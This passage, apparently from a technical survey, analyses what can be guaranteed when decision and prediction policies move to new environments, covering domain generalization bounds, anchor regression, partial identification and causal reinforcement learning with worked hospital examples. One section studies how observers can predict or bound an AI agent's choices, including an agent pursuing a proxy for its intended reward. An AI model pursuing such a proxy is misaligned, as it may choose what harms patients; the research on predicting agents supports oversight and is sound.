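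This method fails when there are infinitely many predictors. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) replaces the number of predictors with the domain shattering dimension, where "domain" means environment. The dimension depends on an error threshold and a margin. If these are 30% and 5 percentage points, a class of predictors shatters a set of environments when, for every way of dividing the set into two groups, some predictor in the class has an error below 25% in every environment of the first group and above 30% in every environment of the second. The dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter.

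Their results are for prediction, but the worked example can illustrate the definition. Here, a policy counts as good in a hospital if it earns more than 0.75 and as bad if it earns less than 0.50.

| Policy | k = 1 | k = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 0 when X₂ is positive | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Action 0 when X₂ + X₁/2 is positive | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Action 0 when X₂ − X₁/2 is positive | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| Always action 0 | 0 | 0 |

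These four policies shatter the two hospitals, because they cover all four combinations of good and bad. They cannot shatter three hospitals, which would take eight policies. Shattering 11 hospitals would take 2,048 policies, so a list of 1,024 fixed policies has a dimension of at most 10.

Dwork and colleagues assume that at least one predictor in the class has an error below the threshold, by slightly more than the margin, in every environment. The learner picks the predictor whose worst error among the n training environments is smallest. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the population in which this predictor exceeds the threshold is then at most a constant times

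(D log² n + log(1/δ)) / n,

where D is the dimension. If D is 10, reducing this share to 5% takes about 200 environments, ignoring constants and logarithms. Dwork and colleagues also prove a lower bound proportional to D/n, after adding a few environments to the family and asking for a slightly smaller error, so no method could do much better in general.

The dimension D is small when environments resemble one another, and it is at most 1 if every predictor's error differs little enough between them. D is always at most a constant times the VC dimension times the logarithm of one over the margin. The VC dimension is the standard measure of how flexible a class of yes-or-no predictors is. So if a class is simple enough to learn in a single environment, a finite number of random environments is enough to learn across the population.

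Choosing a predictor by its highest error in any training environment is essential. Suppose one predictor has an error of 30% everywhere, while another has no error in half the environments and 50% in the rest. Pooling the data favours the second, whose average error is 25%, even though it fails in half the environments.

Dwork and colleagues note that the argument does not depend on yes-or-no labels. To use it for policies, a clinic would also need to estimate each candidate policy's reward in every training hospital, from records collected under a different policy.

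### How many records from each environment

Dwork and colleagues assume that each training environment has enough records to measure every predictor's error accurately. Zheng's September 2026 paper asks how many records that takes, and proposes a rule of the form

records per environment ≥ a/n + b,

where a and b depend on the desired accuracy and the complexity of the predictors. With the values Zheng uses as an illustration and a target of 0.1, this is about 921/n + 50. Ten environments would need 142 records each and a hundred would need 59, and the requirement would never fall below 50.

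The theorem behind the rule is false as stated, although the idea of a floor is plausible. Zheng's proof takes the average training loss of one predictor fitted to all the environments to be no higher than that of separate predictors fitted to each, when it is actually no lower. Suppose every label is 1 in half of the environments and 0 in the other half. Any single predictor is wrong half the time on average, while the best separate predictors are never wrong. This gap stays at 0.5 as the numbers of environments and records grow, but Zheng's bound on it shrinks to 0. The conclusion does hold if one predictor in the class is best in every environment, but Zheng wanted to avoid that assumption.

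Zheng's bound covers the average loss over a given list of new environments and does not assume that they were drawn at random. Instead, it adds a term for how far the new distributions are from the training ones. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the bound is vacuous when the two average distances in this term add up to more than about 0.35, because the term alone then exceeds 1. Training data are not enough to calculate the term.

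### Average reward in sequential decisions

*Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies sequential decisions, where an action can affect later situations. The learner has records from n randomly drawn environments and cannot experiment. It must produce one policy for new environments without any data from them.

Their simplest algorithm estimates how well each policy would do in each training environment, deliberately estimating low where records are sparse, and chooses the policy with the highest average estimate. The bound on how far this policy falls short of the best one has two parts. The first shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training environments, so halving it takes four times as many environments. The second depends on how well each environment's records cover the actions the best policy would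 take, so adding environments with equally poor records does not reduce it.

Such bounds can require a very large number of environments. For a second algorithm, Wang and colleagues guarantee that the shortfall stays within a chosen limit with probability at least 2/3. With three actions and a limit of one tenth of the maximum total reward, the guarantee requires about 44,000 training environments and enough records from each. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not establish that.

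Each record also needs a label showing which environment it came from. One example has two equally likely environments and three actions, and the records from each environment mostly show an action that works well there. In the pooled records, the first and third actions always earn 1 and the second always earns 0. A learner without environment labels therefore chooses between the first and third and earns 0 on average across the two environments, whereas the second action would earn 0.5.

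These bounds concern the average reward over the whole population. Wang and colleagues explicitly distinguish this aim from finding the best policy for the worst environment.

### Environments that random sampling misses

A high-probability guarantee is stronger than one about the average, but it still allows the policy to fail in some environments. Suppose that k = 1 in 99.9% of hospitals and k = −3 in the remaining 0.1%. A random sample of 100 hospitals has about a 90% chance of containing none with k = −3. In that case, the policy trained at k = 1 earns 0.98 in every training hospital and almost 0.98 on average across the population. It also satisfies any guarantee that permits failure in 1% of hospitals, even though its worst-case value is −0.21.

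If the hospitals with k = −3 have probability zero, larger samples do not help, because the training data have the same distribution whether or not such hospitals exist. This matters most when an environment is rare in the population but someone has a reason to seek it out, or when a new kind of hospital opens after sampling.

A high-probability guarantee covers every environment if the permitted share of failures is smaller than the probability of the rarest environment. With 200 equally likely hospitals, that share has to be below 0.5%. Even for a single fixed policy that fails at one hospital, it takes 598 random draws to have a 95% chance of including that hospital, whereas visiting every hospital once takes only 200 visits.

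The sampling assumption may also be wrong. Hospitals that share their records are often large research centres, and even a random sample of them does not justify conclusions about small rural clinics.

### What synthetic environments can add

When there is only one training environment, a learner can create others by reweighting its records. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, October 2026) presents an approach of this kind for prediction, which weights each record according to the value that the predictor assigns to it.

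Suppose a predictor has a mean squared error of 0.5 among patients with low predictions and 1.5 among an equal number with high predictions. Its overall error is 1, but it rises to 1.5 in a synthetic hospital that contains only the patients with high predictions. If the error is the same at every level of the prediction, reweighting patients by their predictions cannot change it. Yang and colleagues therefore add a penalty for uneven errors to the usual training loss. They prove that minimizing the total is equivalent to minimizing a worst-case loss over these reweightings, with a penalty for more extreme ones.

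The causal predictor has even errors if it is the true function of the causes of Y and the remaining noise is independent of its predictions, so evenness can help to find it. But other predictors can have even errors too, and Yang and colleagues must also assume that none of the predictors with even errors is correlated with the noise in the equation for Y. This assumption cannot be tested with a single training distribution.

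The condition fails in the worked example when we predict the reward of action 0, X₂ + U, from records with k = 1. The causal predictor, X₂, has a mean squared error of 1 at every predicted value. The ordinary least-squares predictor, X₂ + X₁/2, has a mean squared error of 0.5 at every predicted value. Both have a penalty of zero, so the method selects the least-squares predictor, which has the smaller error but uses X₁. Yang and colleagues show that the same happens whenever the context and the outcome are jointly normal and the class of predictors includes the least-squares one.

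More elaborate weights based on the context would not solve this problem. Reweighting changes how common each kind of patient is, but not the distribution of the outcome given the context. Among the reweighted patients, the expected value of U is still X₁/2, so no synthetic hospital made from these records can behave like one with k = −1.

Synthetic environments can therefore protect against some changes in the mix of patients, but they cannot replace hospitals where the relationship between context and outcome differs. Synthetic and observed environments can be used together. On gene-perturbation data, Yang and colleagues combined their penalty with a method that uses observed environments, and the combination had the smallest worst-case error in most settings they tried.

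## What can be bounded when test environments change in ways training never showed?

Training hospitals may differ in patient age but barely in patient weight. Their records then show how outcomes respond to a shift in age but contain little evidence about a new hospital where patients are much heavier. The worst case is then often only partially identified, meaning that the training data confine it to a range.

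*Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2025) calculates what a learner can still guarantee when test environments change in ways training never showed. The result is for linear prediction, not for policies.

### What a shift reveals

In their model, each environment adds its own shift to the context variables X, and the outcome Y depends linearly on the result:

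X = shift + η

Y = β · X + ξ.

Here β is the list of causal coefficients, and η and ξ are noise terms with mean zero. The shift is independent of the noise, but a hidden confounder can make η and ξ correlated. β and the noise distribution are the same in every environment, so an environment can shift the context variables but cannot act directly on the outcome or the hidden confounder.

Suppose there are two context variables, X₁ and X₂. In an unshifted training hospital, they are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the best linear prediction of Y is X₁ + 0.5X₂, with a mean squared error of 1. A second training hospital has a higher average X₁ but the same average X₂. If average Y rises by 0.6 for each unit increase in average X₁, the causal coefficient of X₁ must be 0.6. Confounding accounts for the other 0.4 of its coefficient in the unshifted hospital.

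Nothing similar is available for X₂. Its coefficient of 0.5 may be entirely causal, or the causal coefficient may be −0.8, with confounding adding 1.3. Both possibilities produce the same training data, as in the earlier argument with two worlds. They differ only when X₂ shifts. If its average rises by 1, Y's average rises by 0.5 in the first case and falls by 0.8 in the second.

A direction of shift can also be a combination of variables. If a hospital raises the averages of X₁ and X₂ by the same amount, its records determine the sum of their causal coefficients but not the difference. In general, the training data determine β only along the directions in which the training environments shifted. With 15 context variables and six independent shifts, nine directions remain unseen.

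### The worst case over models and shifts

A worst case over environments is normally a single supremum, the smallest number that the error never exceeds. When several models fit the training data, each has its own worst case, so Kostin and colleagues take a second supremum over the models:

worst-case error = sup over models that fit the training data of (sup over allowed shifts of the expected squared error).

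They limit seen and unseen shifts separately. In seen directions, the mean squared shift can be up to λ times its value in the pooled training data. In unseen directions, it can be up to λ′. The worst-case error of a linear predictor is then

λ′(K + w)² + λD + E₀.

The last term, E₀, is the predictor's error in the unshifted environment. D is the mean squared difference between how far the training shifts move the outcome and how far they move the prediction. With enough records, the training data determine both exactly.

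The first term comes from the unseen directions, where w is the size of the predictor's weights and K is the largest possible size of the causal coefficients. The two add because the causal coefficients could point opposite to the predictor's weights and still fit the data.

K needs an assumption from the user, who must choose an upper limit on the overall size of β, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients. If this limit is 1 and the identified part has size 0.6, as in the example, then

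K = √(1² − 0.6²) = 0.8.

When the causal coefficient of X₂ is −0.8 and λ′ = 10, a predictor that ignores X₂ has a first term of 10 × 0.8² = 6.4. Giving X₂ a weight of 0.5 raises the term to 10 × 1.3² = 16.9, because a shift in X₂ then moves the prediction and the outcome in opposite directions.

Without a limit on the coefficients, K is infinite, and so is the worst-case error of every predictor whenever λ′ is above zero. Raising the limit from 1 to 2 increases the first term for the predictor that ignores X₂ from 6.4 to 36.4. If the user chooses 1 but the true coefficient of X₂ is −1.5, the shift contributes up to 22.5. The guarantee is then false, and no amount of training data from these two hospitals would reveal the mistake.

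The model contains an invariant relationship, but that alone does not solve the problem, because a learner cannot find the relationship from the training data. If the coefficient of X₂ is −0.8, the causal predictor 0.6X₁ − 0.8X₂ has an error of 2.85 however far the context shifts. But if the learner guesses −0.8 and the true coefficient is 0.8, the error at λ′ = 10 can reach 28.45.

### When it is best to ignore a variable

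Ignoring X₂ gives up some accuracy in the unshifted hospital, where it helps to predict Y. The best choice therefore depends on how large the unseen shifts may be. Here E₀ rises by (0.5 − w)² when the weight on X₂ is w instead of 0.5, while the unseen term is λ′(0.8 + w)². The weight that minimizes the sum is

w = (0.5 − 0.8λ′)/(1 + λ′),

as long as this is positive. It falls from 0.5 at λ′ = 0 to zero at λ′ = 0.625 and stays at zero after that. Since X₂ has a standard deviation of 1, a predictor should ignore it once unseen shifts may have a typical size of about 0.8 standard deviations.

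Kostin and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists in their general model. If unseen shifts can exceed it, the best linear predictor gives no weight to the directions in which they may occur. The formula for the worst-case error shows exactly when ignoring these directions is optimal. The best predictor that ignores them has an error in the unshifted environment, and λ′K must be at least the size of the covariance between that error and the variables in the ignored directions. In the example the covariance is 0.5, so the threshold is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The paper states a different formula for the threshold, which can give too low a value when the context variables are correlated.

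Once the best predictor ignores X₂, its worst-case error rises by K² = 0.64 for each unit of λ′, and no other linear predictor has a slower rise. If only X₁ shifts, as it did in training, a learner can keep the error below 1.16 for shifts of any size by moving its coefficient towards 0.6.

### Anchor regression

Anchor regression, which Dominik Rothenhäusler and colleagues published in 2021, is a method for seen shifts. Its "anchor" is a variable that produces the shifts, such as the identity of the hospital. It minimizes λD + E₀, the worst-case error without the unseen term. With λ = 1 it equals ordinary least squares on the pooled training data, and as λ increases its coefficients move towards the causal ones in the seen directions.

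Suppose the mean squared shift of X₁ in the pooled training data is 1, and new hospitals may have shifts three times as large, so λ = 9. Anchor regression then gives X₁ a coefficient of 0.64, while least squares gives it 0.8. Both give X₂ a coefficient of 0.5. The table shows the worst-case errors of both methods and of a predictor that uses 0.64 for X₁ and ignores X₂.

| λ′ | Pooled least squares | Anchor regression | Ignoring X₂ | Best linear predictor |
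|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40 | 1.14 | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| 0.1 | 1.57 | 1.31 | 1.46 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 3.09 | 2.83 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 10 | 18.30 | 18.04 | 7.79 | 7.79 |

Anchor regression is optimal when there are no unseen shifts and close to optimal when they are very small. At λ′ = 10, its worst-case error is more than twice the best possible and almost the same as least squares. Increasing λ would not help, because it only changes the coefficient of X₁. Someone unsure about new hospitals would therefore gain almost nothing here by asking for more robustness to the kind of shift seen in training.

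Kostin and colleagues show that this pattern holds in general and also applies to a later method, distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG). DRIG handles training environments that change the spread of the context variables as well as their averages. Neither method penalizes weights in unseen directions, so strong confounding in those directions can make their errors grow quickly.

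The researchers also tested the theory on simulated data with 15 context variables, one unshifted environment and six shifted ones. They chose the least favourable causal coefficients that the training data allowed. When the test shifts stayed in directions seen in training, the error of anchor regression levelled off while that of least squares kept rising. When the test shifts included two unseen directions, all the errors rose, but much faster for anchor regression and least squares than for the predictor designed for partial identification.

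### The gene-expression experiment

Real data may not follow a linear model with additive shifts. To test whether the conclusions still hold, Kostin and colleagues used measurements of gene activity in individual human cells. The dataset covers 622 genes and about 163,000 cells. Experimenters had suppressed a single gene in some cells and left the others undisturbed.

The researchers selected 28 genes that were always active in undisturbed cells and predicted each gene's activity from the three genes most strongly related to it. Suppressing a predictor gene shifts that gene's activity, so each prediction problem has three possible directions of shift.

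Each training set combined 10,691 undisturbed cells with 20 cells in which one predictor gene was suppressed. The test sets contained new cells with the same gene suppressed, cells with one of the other two predictor genes suppressed, or a mixture. Cells with one of the other two genes suppressed represented unseen shifts and made up 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of a test set. The researchers also varied the strength of the shift by first using only the test cells closest to the undisturbed average and then adding more distant ones.

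When the test data had no unseen shifts, anchor regression and DRIG had the smallest errors, as the theory predicts. When the test data included unseen shifts, both did worse than ordinary least squares. The predictor designed for partial identification then did better than anchor regression and DRIG, and its advantage grew with the share of unseen shifts. Its error stayed fairly stable as the shifts became stronger, while those of the earlier invariance methods rose considerably.

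The result is useful evidence that the method can help outside its own model, but it does not test the worst-case guarantee. The reported errors are averages over 28 genes and three training sets per gene, so a large failure on one gene might not show in the average. The researchers also set K to 1 in advance and could not tell from the training data whether the true coefficients were within that limit.

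### Other assumptions about the possible changes

The unseen term is large because the user knows so little about the unseen directions. In the 2024 conference version of their paper, Kostin and colleagues contrast their approach with partial transportability, a related method that uses a known causal graph. A graph can rule out some models that fit the training data. In the example, if a clinic knew that X₂ had no effect on Y, K would be zero, and a predictor that ignored X₂ would have the same error however far X₂ shifted.

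Even without outcomes, contexts from the new hospital show which variables have shifted and by how much, so the clinic can replace a cautious guess at λ′ with an estimate. If X₂ has not shifted, the clinic has no reason to ignore it. But the contexts do not reveal the causal coefficient of X₂, so K stays the same.

Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, take a different approach. Their result for linear prediction needs only two training environments in which the variables have finite variances. The true relationship between X and Y may be non-linear, and it may even differ between the two environments. They still obtain an exact formula for the worst-case error:

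average error in the two environments + (λ/2) × a penalty for instability.

The penalty is zero for predictors whose coefficients match the way X and Y change together between the environments. In the two-hospital example, it is zero when the coefficient of X₁ is 0.6, whatever the coefficient of X₂.

The formula is exact because the set of new environments is defined to fit it. Beyond the average variation in training, a new environment may add variation only in the directions in which the two training environments differ, and Y must respond to that added variation as it did in training. The set therefore excludes a large new shift in X₂, so weaker assumptions about the data have not protected against shifts in unseen directions.

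Berarducci and colleagues also show that a stable predictor need not be causal. In one simulation, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. The second environment shifts all three variables, although the model of Kostin and colleagues does not allow direct shifts in Y. The causal coefficients are 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂, but the most stable predictor has estimated coefficients of 0.44 and −0.92. It uses X₂ because X₂ carries information about the direct shift in Y. This is a good choice if later environments shift Y in a similar way, but could be a poor one if they shift only X₂.

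### Bounding an agent's decisions

Partial identification also limits what an observer can predict about an agent's decisions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an AI agent that has learned to make one-step decisions in a training environment. An observer has records of the context, decisions and rewards from that environment, and wants to predict what the agent will do after the environment shifts.

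The analysis assumes that an internal causal model can describe the agent's behaviour, and that the agent chooses the decision with the highest expected reward in that model. The agent is grounded in the training environment if, for each decision, its model assigns every combination of variable values the same probability as the real environment does. Grounding is plausible for an agent trained there for a long time, but it does not determine what the model implies about other environments.

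The preference gap between two decisions is the difference between their expected rewards after the shift, calculated in the agent's internal model. The observer knows only that this model is one of those that fit the records. So the observer can rule out a decision exactly when some alternative has a positive preference gap over it in every one of these models.

In the medical example of Bellot and colleagues, an agent chooses between treatments 0 and 1. The reward is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise. A yes-or-no blood-pressure reading, Z, is 1 for 40% of patients and may share hidden causes with the outcome. The agent will then treat patients who also take a second drug, which sets Z to 1 for all of them.

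Among the patients whose reading was already 1, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. The second drug changes nothing for these patients. For the other 60%, nobody has observed what either treatment does once the reading is 1, so each treatment could work for all of them or for none.

| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with Z = 1 in training who did well, as a share of all patients | 20% | 40% |
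| Possible success rate once Z = 1 for everyone | 20% to 80% | 40% to 100% |
| Success rate in one model that fits the records | 20% | 80% |
| Success rate in another model that fits the records | 80% | 40% |

The preference gap of treatment 1 over treatment 0 could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. The gap of treatment 0 over treatment 1 could be as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Neither minimum is positive, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment. The records are still informative, because without them each gap could be as low as −1.

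For a yes-or-no reward and no other context, the condition for ruling out decision d* in favour of decision d is

P(Z = z and success, under d) + P(Z = z and failure, under d*) > 1,

where z is the value that the shift imposes and both probabilities come from training. Here the sum for ruling out treatment 0 is only 0.4 + 0.2. It could exceed 1 if the imposed value were more common. If 80% of the training patients had a reading of 1 and the treatments worked equally well for them as before, the sum would be 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. The agent would then certainly not choose treatment 0.

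As in the search for invariant sets, the records must also include every decision in every situation.

### Weaker and stronger assumptions about the agent

Bellot and colleagues recalculate the medical example under several weaker assumptions. The table gives the lowest possible preference gap in each case.

| Assumption | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact grounding, and the shift sets Z to 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
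| Internal probabilities may be wrong by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The agent maximizes a proxy for the reward | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The shift is unknown, but 90% of new patients have Z = 1 | −0.56 | −1 |
| The shift in Z is completely unknown | −1 | −1 |

The figures in the second row come from a search over randomly sampled models, so they slightly understate the uncertainty. If the probability of each event can be wrong by the full 0.1 under either treatment, the lowest gaps are −0.6 and −0.9.

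In the third row, the agent has learned to pursue a proxy that usually accompanies the patient's recovery. The observer assumes only that when a patient does well, the proxy indicates success at least 90% of the time. This gives lower bounds of 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64 and 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the reward, both bounds fall to −1.

In the fourth row, the agent moves to an older population, and the bounds apply to patients with a reading of 1. The observer knows how common that reading is but not how the underlying biology has changed. The formula is not exact here, so the agent's choice may be more predictable than the bounds indicate. With no information about the shift, the bound is vacuous. Bellot and colleagues prove that the bound is always vacuous when the observer knows only which variables may change, no matter how many records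 exist from a single training environment.

An agent may also treat two decisions as equivalent when their expected rewards are close. The observer can then predict its choice only if those rewards differ by more than some positive margin.

Knowledge of the causal structure, however, can turn an uninformative range into a definite answer. If the observer knew that Z and the outcome had no hidden common causes, the success rates for patients with Z = 1 would apply to everyone after the shift. Treatment 1 would then work for 100% of patients and treatment 0 for 50%, so the observer could rule out treatment 0. Earlier sections relied on this kind of invariance.

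Grounding in more than one environment can also help. Suppose a shift will fix both blood pressure and weight, and each already has the required value in 80% of patients, independently of the other, so 64% of patients have both. If treatment 1 always works for these patients and treatment 0 works half the time, the lowest possible gap in success rate of treatment 1 over treatment 0 after the shift is 0.64 + 0.32 − 1 = −0.04. Suppose the agent has also learned in an environment where a drug fixed blood pressure at the required value, with the same success rates among patients of the required weight. These patients make up 80% of that environment, so the lowest possible gap rises to 0.80 + 0.40 − 1 = 0.20, and the observer can rule out treatment 0.

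If an agent chooses optimally under a wide enough range of shifts, an observer who knows its reward function can recover its causal model exactly from the points at which the agent changes its decision. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents this theorem, which Richens and Everitt proved earlier.

The medical example can illustrate this. In training, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, a gap of 0.2. Suppose a share q of new patients take the second drug, and the agent knows q but not which patients they are. If it switches from treatment 1 to treatment 0 when q passes one third, the two treatments must have equal expected rewards at that point:

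⅓ × gap with the second drug + ⅔ × 0.2 = 0.

The gap with the second drug is therefore −0.4. The observer has learned this from the agent's choices without seeing any outcome after the shift.

The inference fails if the agent is less competent than the observer supposes. For agents that pursue goals over several steps, *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that an observer can sometimes construct a false model in which a poorly performing policy appears to perform well. The observer then cannot identify the true dynamics from the policy alone and needs separate evidence that the agent achieves its goals.

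### Predicting a choice and guaranteeing a reward

Predicting the agent's choice perfectly does not guarantee a good result. Suppose the observer learns that the agent will choose treatment 0 for patients who take the second drug. The success rate for those patients could still be anywhere from 20% to 80%. The agent's internal model may match the training environment exactly and still be wrong about the new one, because many models make the same predictions in training but different ones after the shift.

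Ruling out a decision does have a consequence for reward when the agent is grounded and pursues the intended reward. The real environment is then one of the models that fit the records, so if treatment 0 is worse than treatment 1 in all of these models, it is also worse for real patients. This does not follow if the agent pursues a proxy goal, since it may reject the treatment that is better for the patient because that treatment scores badly on the proxy.

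A clinic that chooses the policy itself does not need to predict the agent and can use the ranges of success rates directly. Always giving treatment 1 guarantees a success rate of 40%, compared with 20% for treatment 0. The worst-case regret is 0.4 for treatment 1 and 0.8 for treatment 0. Giving treatment 1 with probability two thirds, and treatment 0 otherwise, lowers the worst-case regret to about 0.27 because the clinic never gives every patient the worse treatment. But this policy guarantees a success rate of only about 33%, so the clinic has to choose between a higher guaranteed success rate and a lower worst-case regret.

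## Do the guarantees hold for decisions made in sequence?

In a contextual bandit, today's action has no effect on tomorrow's context. When actions do affect later contexts, a stable reward equation is not enough to make the same action best everywhere. Suppose that treating an infection today gives a reward of 1 and waiting gives 0. Tomorrow's reward is 2, or 0 if the infection has become resistant. Treatment never causes resistance in hospital A and always causes it in hospital B.

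Treating today gives a total reward of 3 in hospital A but 1 in hospital B, and waiting gives 2 in both. Treating is therefore the better first action in A and waiting is better in B, even though the reward for each action in each situation is the same in both hospitals. A guarantee for sequential decisions therefore also needs an assumption about how situations develop.

### States, discounting and blocks

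The usual model of sequential decisions is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action. Once the current state is known, earlier states give no further information about the future. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), defines the best policy as the one with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

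Discounting means that a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts about 0.37 times as much. The value of a policy in a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onward. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

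Often the agent sees only an observation, such as a camera image, and has to work out the state from it. This is always possible in a block Markov decision process, because no two states can produce the same observation. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this condition decodability. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to extend invariance to this model. Its environments share the same hidden states, dynamics and rewards, and differ only in the observations that the states produce. For example, a dishwashing robot may work in kitchens with different wallpaper.

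A block model assumes that the full observation determines the state. This excludes the kind of hidden confounder that made invariance useful in the worked example, where X₁ and X₂ together do not determine U. If every observation occurred in training, a learner could therefore pool its records. But a new environment can produce observations that never occurred in training. The bandit theorems avoid this problem by requiring every context to be possible in every environment.

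If two states can produce the same observation, some error is unavoidable. For example, if the two states are equally likely and have values of 20 and 60, any single estimate of the value is wrong by at least 20 on average. Zhang and colleagues give a lower bound of this kind. They note that the problem can be arbitrarily hard if the environments have no observations in common, so they concentrate on cases such as an observation that lists the state variables alongside irrelevant ones.

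### Why direct causes are not enough

In the benchmark task CartPole, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the current reward. But an upright pole is more likely to stay up if it is motionless than if it is already falling, so predicting future rewards also requires the velocities of the cart and the pole. In a one-step problem, the agent could ignore both velocities.

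Zhang and colleagues therefore keep all the causal ancestors of the reward, meaning its direct causes, their causes at the previous step, and so on. They prove that this set gives a valid summary in every environment of the family. If two observations agree on these variables, any given action has the same expected reward in both cases and leads to the same distribution over the next summary.

The theorem requires the environments to differ only in variables outside this set. A longer pole violates this requirement because it changes how the angle develops, whereas new wallpaper does not. A change in the dynamics can make the old policy perform badly even if it uses exactly the right variables. For sequential decisions, it is therefore too strong to describe a policy that relies only on causal predictors as inherently robust to distribution shift, as the survey by da Costa Cunha and colleagues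 does.

To find the reward's ancestors, the method applies invariant causal prediction to the reward and then to each cause it finds. If no training environment disturbs an ancestor of the reward and the agent acts at random, the reward has the same distribution in every training environment. The empty set then passes the invariance test, and because the method keeps only variables that appear in every accepted set, it finds no ancestors. The search therefore works only if the training environments disturb the reward's ancestors, which the theorem assumes they don't.

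In the paper's simulation with three variables, the training environments change the noise in all of them, including the two causal ones. The search succeeds, but these environments don't share the same dynamics. Environments with the same dynamics but different starting states could in principle satisfy both requirements.

The simulation does show the benefit of a correct summary. The irrelevant third variable took different values in the new environments. A linear predictor based on the two causal variables had no extra error there, but one fitted to all three gave the third some weight, so its error could grow without limit.

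### Two bounds and when they become vacuous

For summaries that a neural network learns, Zhang and colleagues give two bounds. The first concerns a model that predicts the next summary from the current one:

expected error in the test environment ≤ δ + 2LW.

Here δ is the largest expected error on training states, and L limits how quickly the dynamics can change with the summary. W is the Wasserstein distance between the summaries visited in training and those visited in the test, the smallest average distance one distribution would have to move to become the other. Suppose δ = 0.05, L = 1 and the cart is on average 0.5 units further to the right in the test, with the same spread. The bound is then 1.05, and nearly all of it comes from the shift.

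Calculating W requires observations from the test environment. W also depends on the policy, because the policy influences which states the agent visits. Zhang and colleagues say the theorem's requirements are difficult to guarantee in practice.

The second bound concerns value. Let J_R be the largest error in the predicted reward and J_D the largest Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next summary. L now limits how much the policy's value can change per unit of distance between summaries. If B is the largest error in value, then one step contributes at most J_R from the reward and γLJ_D from the prediction of the next summary, and the error from later steps is at most γB. So B ≤ J_R + γLJ_D + γB, which gives

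B ≤ (J_R + γLJ_D)/(1 − γ).

The table gives this bound when both errors are 0.05 and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

| L | γ = 0.9 (no value exceeds 10) | γ = 0.99 (no value exceeds 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 10 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 55 |
| 20 | 9.5 | 104 |

The bound is vacuous when J_R + γLJ_D is at least 1, as in the last cell. It becomes vacuous sooner for a learner choosing a policy, because the learner may overestimate the policy it picks and underestimate the best one, and so can lose up to twice the bound. At L = 10 and γ = 0.99, twice the bound is 109, which is already vacuous.

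For a fixed L, a longer horizon hardly changes the bound as a share of the largest possible value, but L usually grows with the horizon. Suppose two states are one unit apart, and one leads to a reward of 1 at every later step while the other leads to 0. Their values differ by 10 at γ = 0.9 and by 100 at γ = 0.99, so L must be at least that large. Even with a perfect model of the reward, the bound becomes vacuous once J_D reaches 0.11 at γ = 0.9 or 0.01 at γ = 0.99.

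J_R and J_D are also suprema over all possible observations, including those that only unseen environments produce, so training data cannot certify them. Zhang and colleagues argue that the errors depend on the total number of records rather than the number of environments, which would be a great advantage over bounds that need many environments. But more records from the same environments reduce the average error on observations like those in training. A million images from two kitchens, for example, do not limit the error in a third kitchen with different wallpaper.

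### Counting errors by how often they matter

Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the suprema with averages weighted by how often the agent visits each situation. In their model, training and test have the same dynamics, rewards and observations and differ only in their starting states. Their example is the children's game of hot and cold on an infinite grid, where the agent is told only whether its last move brought it closer to the goal. It starts within three steps of the goal in training and further away in the test.

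An agent that treats every history of moves and signals as a separate state will encounter histories in the test that it never saw in training. But a summary of the history that takes only eight values, one for each direction of movement, is enough to reach the goal in near-optimal time from any distance. Mustakim and Lehnert bound the test loss even when the test and training share no starting states, and conclude that a smaller set of summaries can improve test performance.

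Another of their results shows how expensive unseen histories are without such a summary, even when the starting states do not change. Let p be the share of discounted time that the best policy spends in histories the agent did not see while learning. If the agent acts optimally in all the others and rewards lie between 0 and 1, its loss is at most

p/(1 − γ)².

At γ = 0.99 this is 50 when p is 0.5%, and it reaches the vacuous value of 100 when p is 1%.

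A loss that large is possible because the first decision makes up 1% of the discounted time, and an irreversible mistake there can lose the whole 100. In a one-step problem with the same range of rewards, unseen contexts that make up 1% of cases can lower the average reward by at most 0.01.

### Evidence from experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots with two training environments at a time. It predicted a running robot's movements against new background colours more accurately than the alternatives did. With new camera angles, its error in imitating an expert still rose, but more slowly than that of the other methods.

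Sonar and colleagues also test a change in dynamics, which the block model does not allow. Their algorithm, invariant policy optimization, gives each training environment its own policy and acts on the average of these policies. It adjusts them in turn, each time to improve the average policy's reward in the corresponding environment. Under technical conditions, the points where no single adjustment can improve that reward correspond to policies that satisfy the shared-best-action condition. The table compares the algorithm with standard training in environments that were not used to train either.

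| Test | Standard training | Invariant policy optimization |
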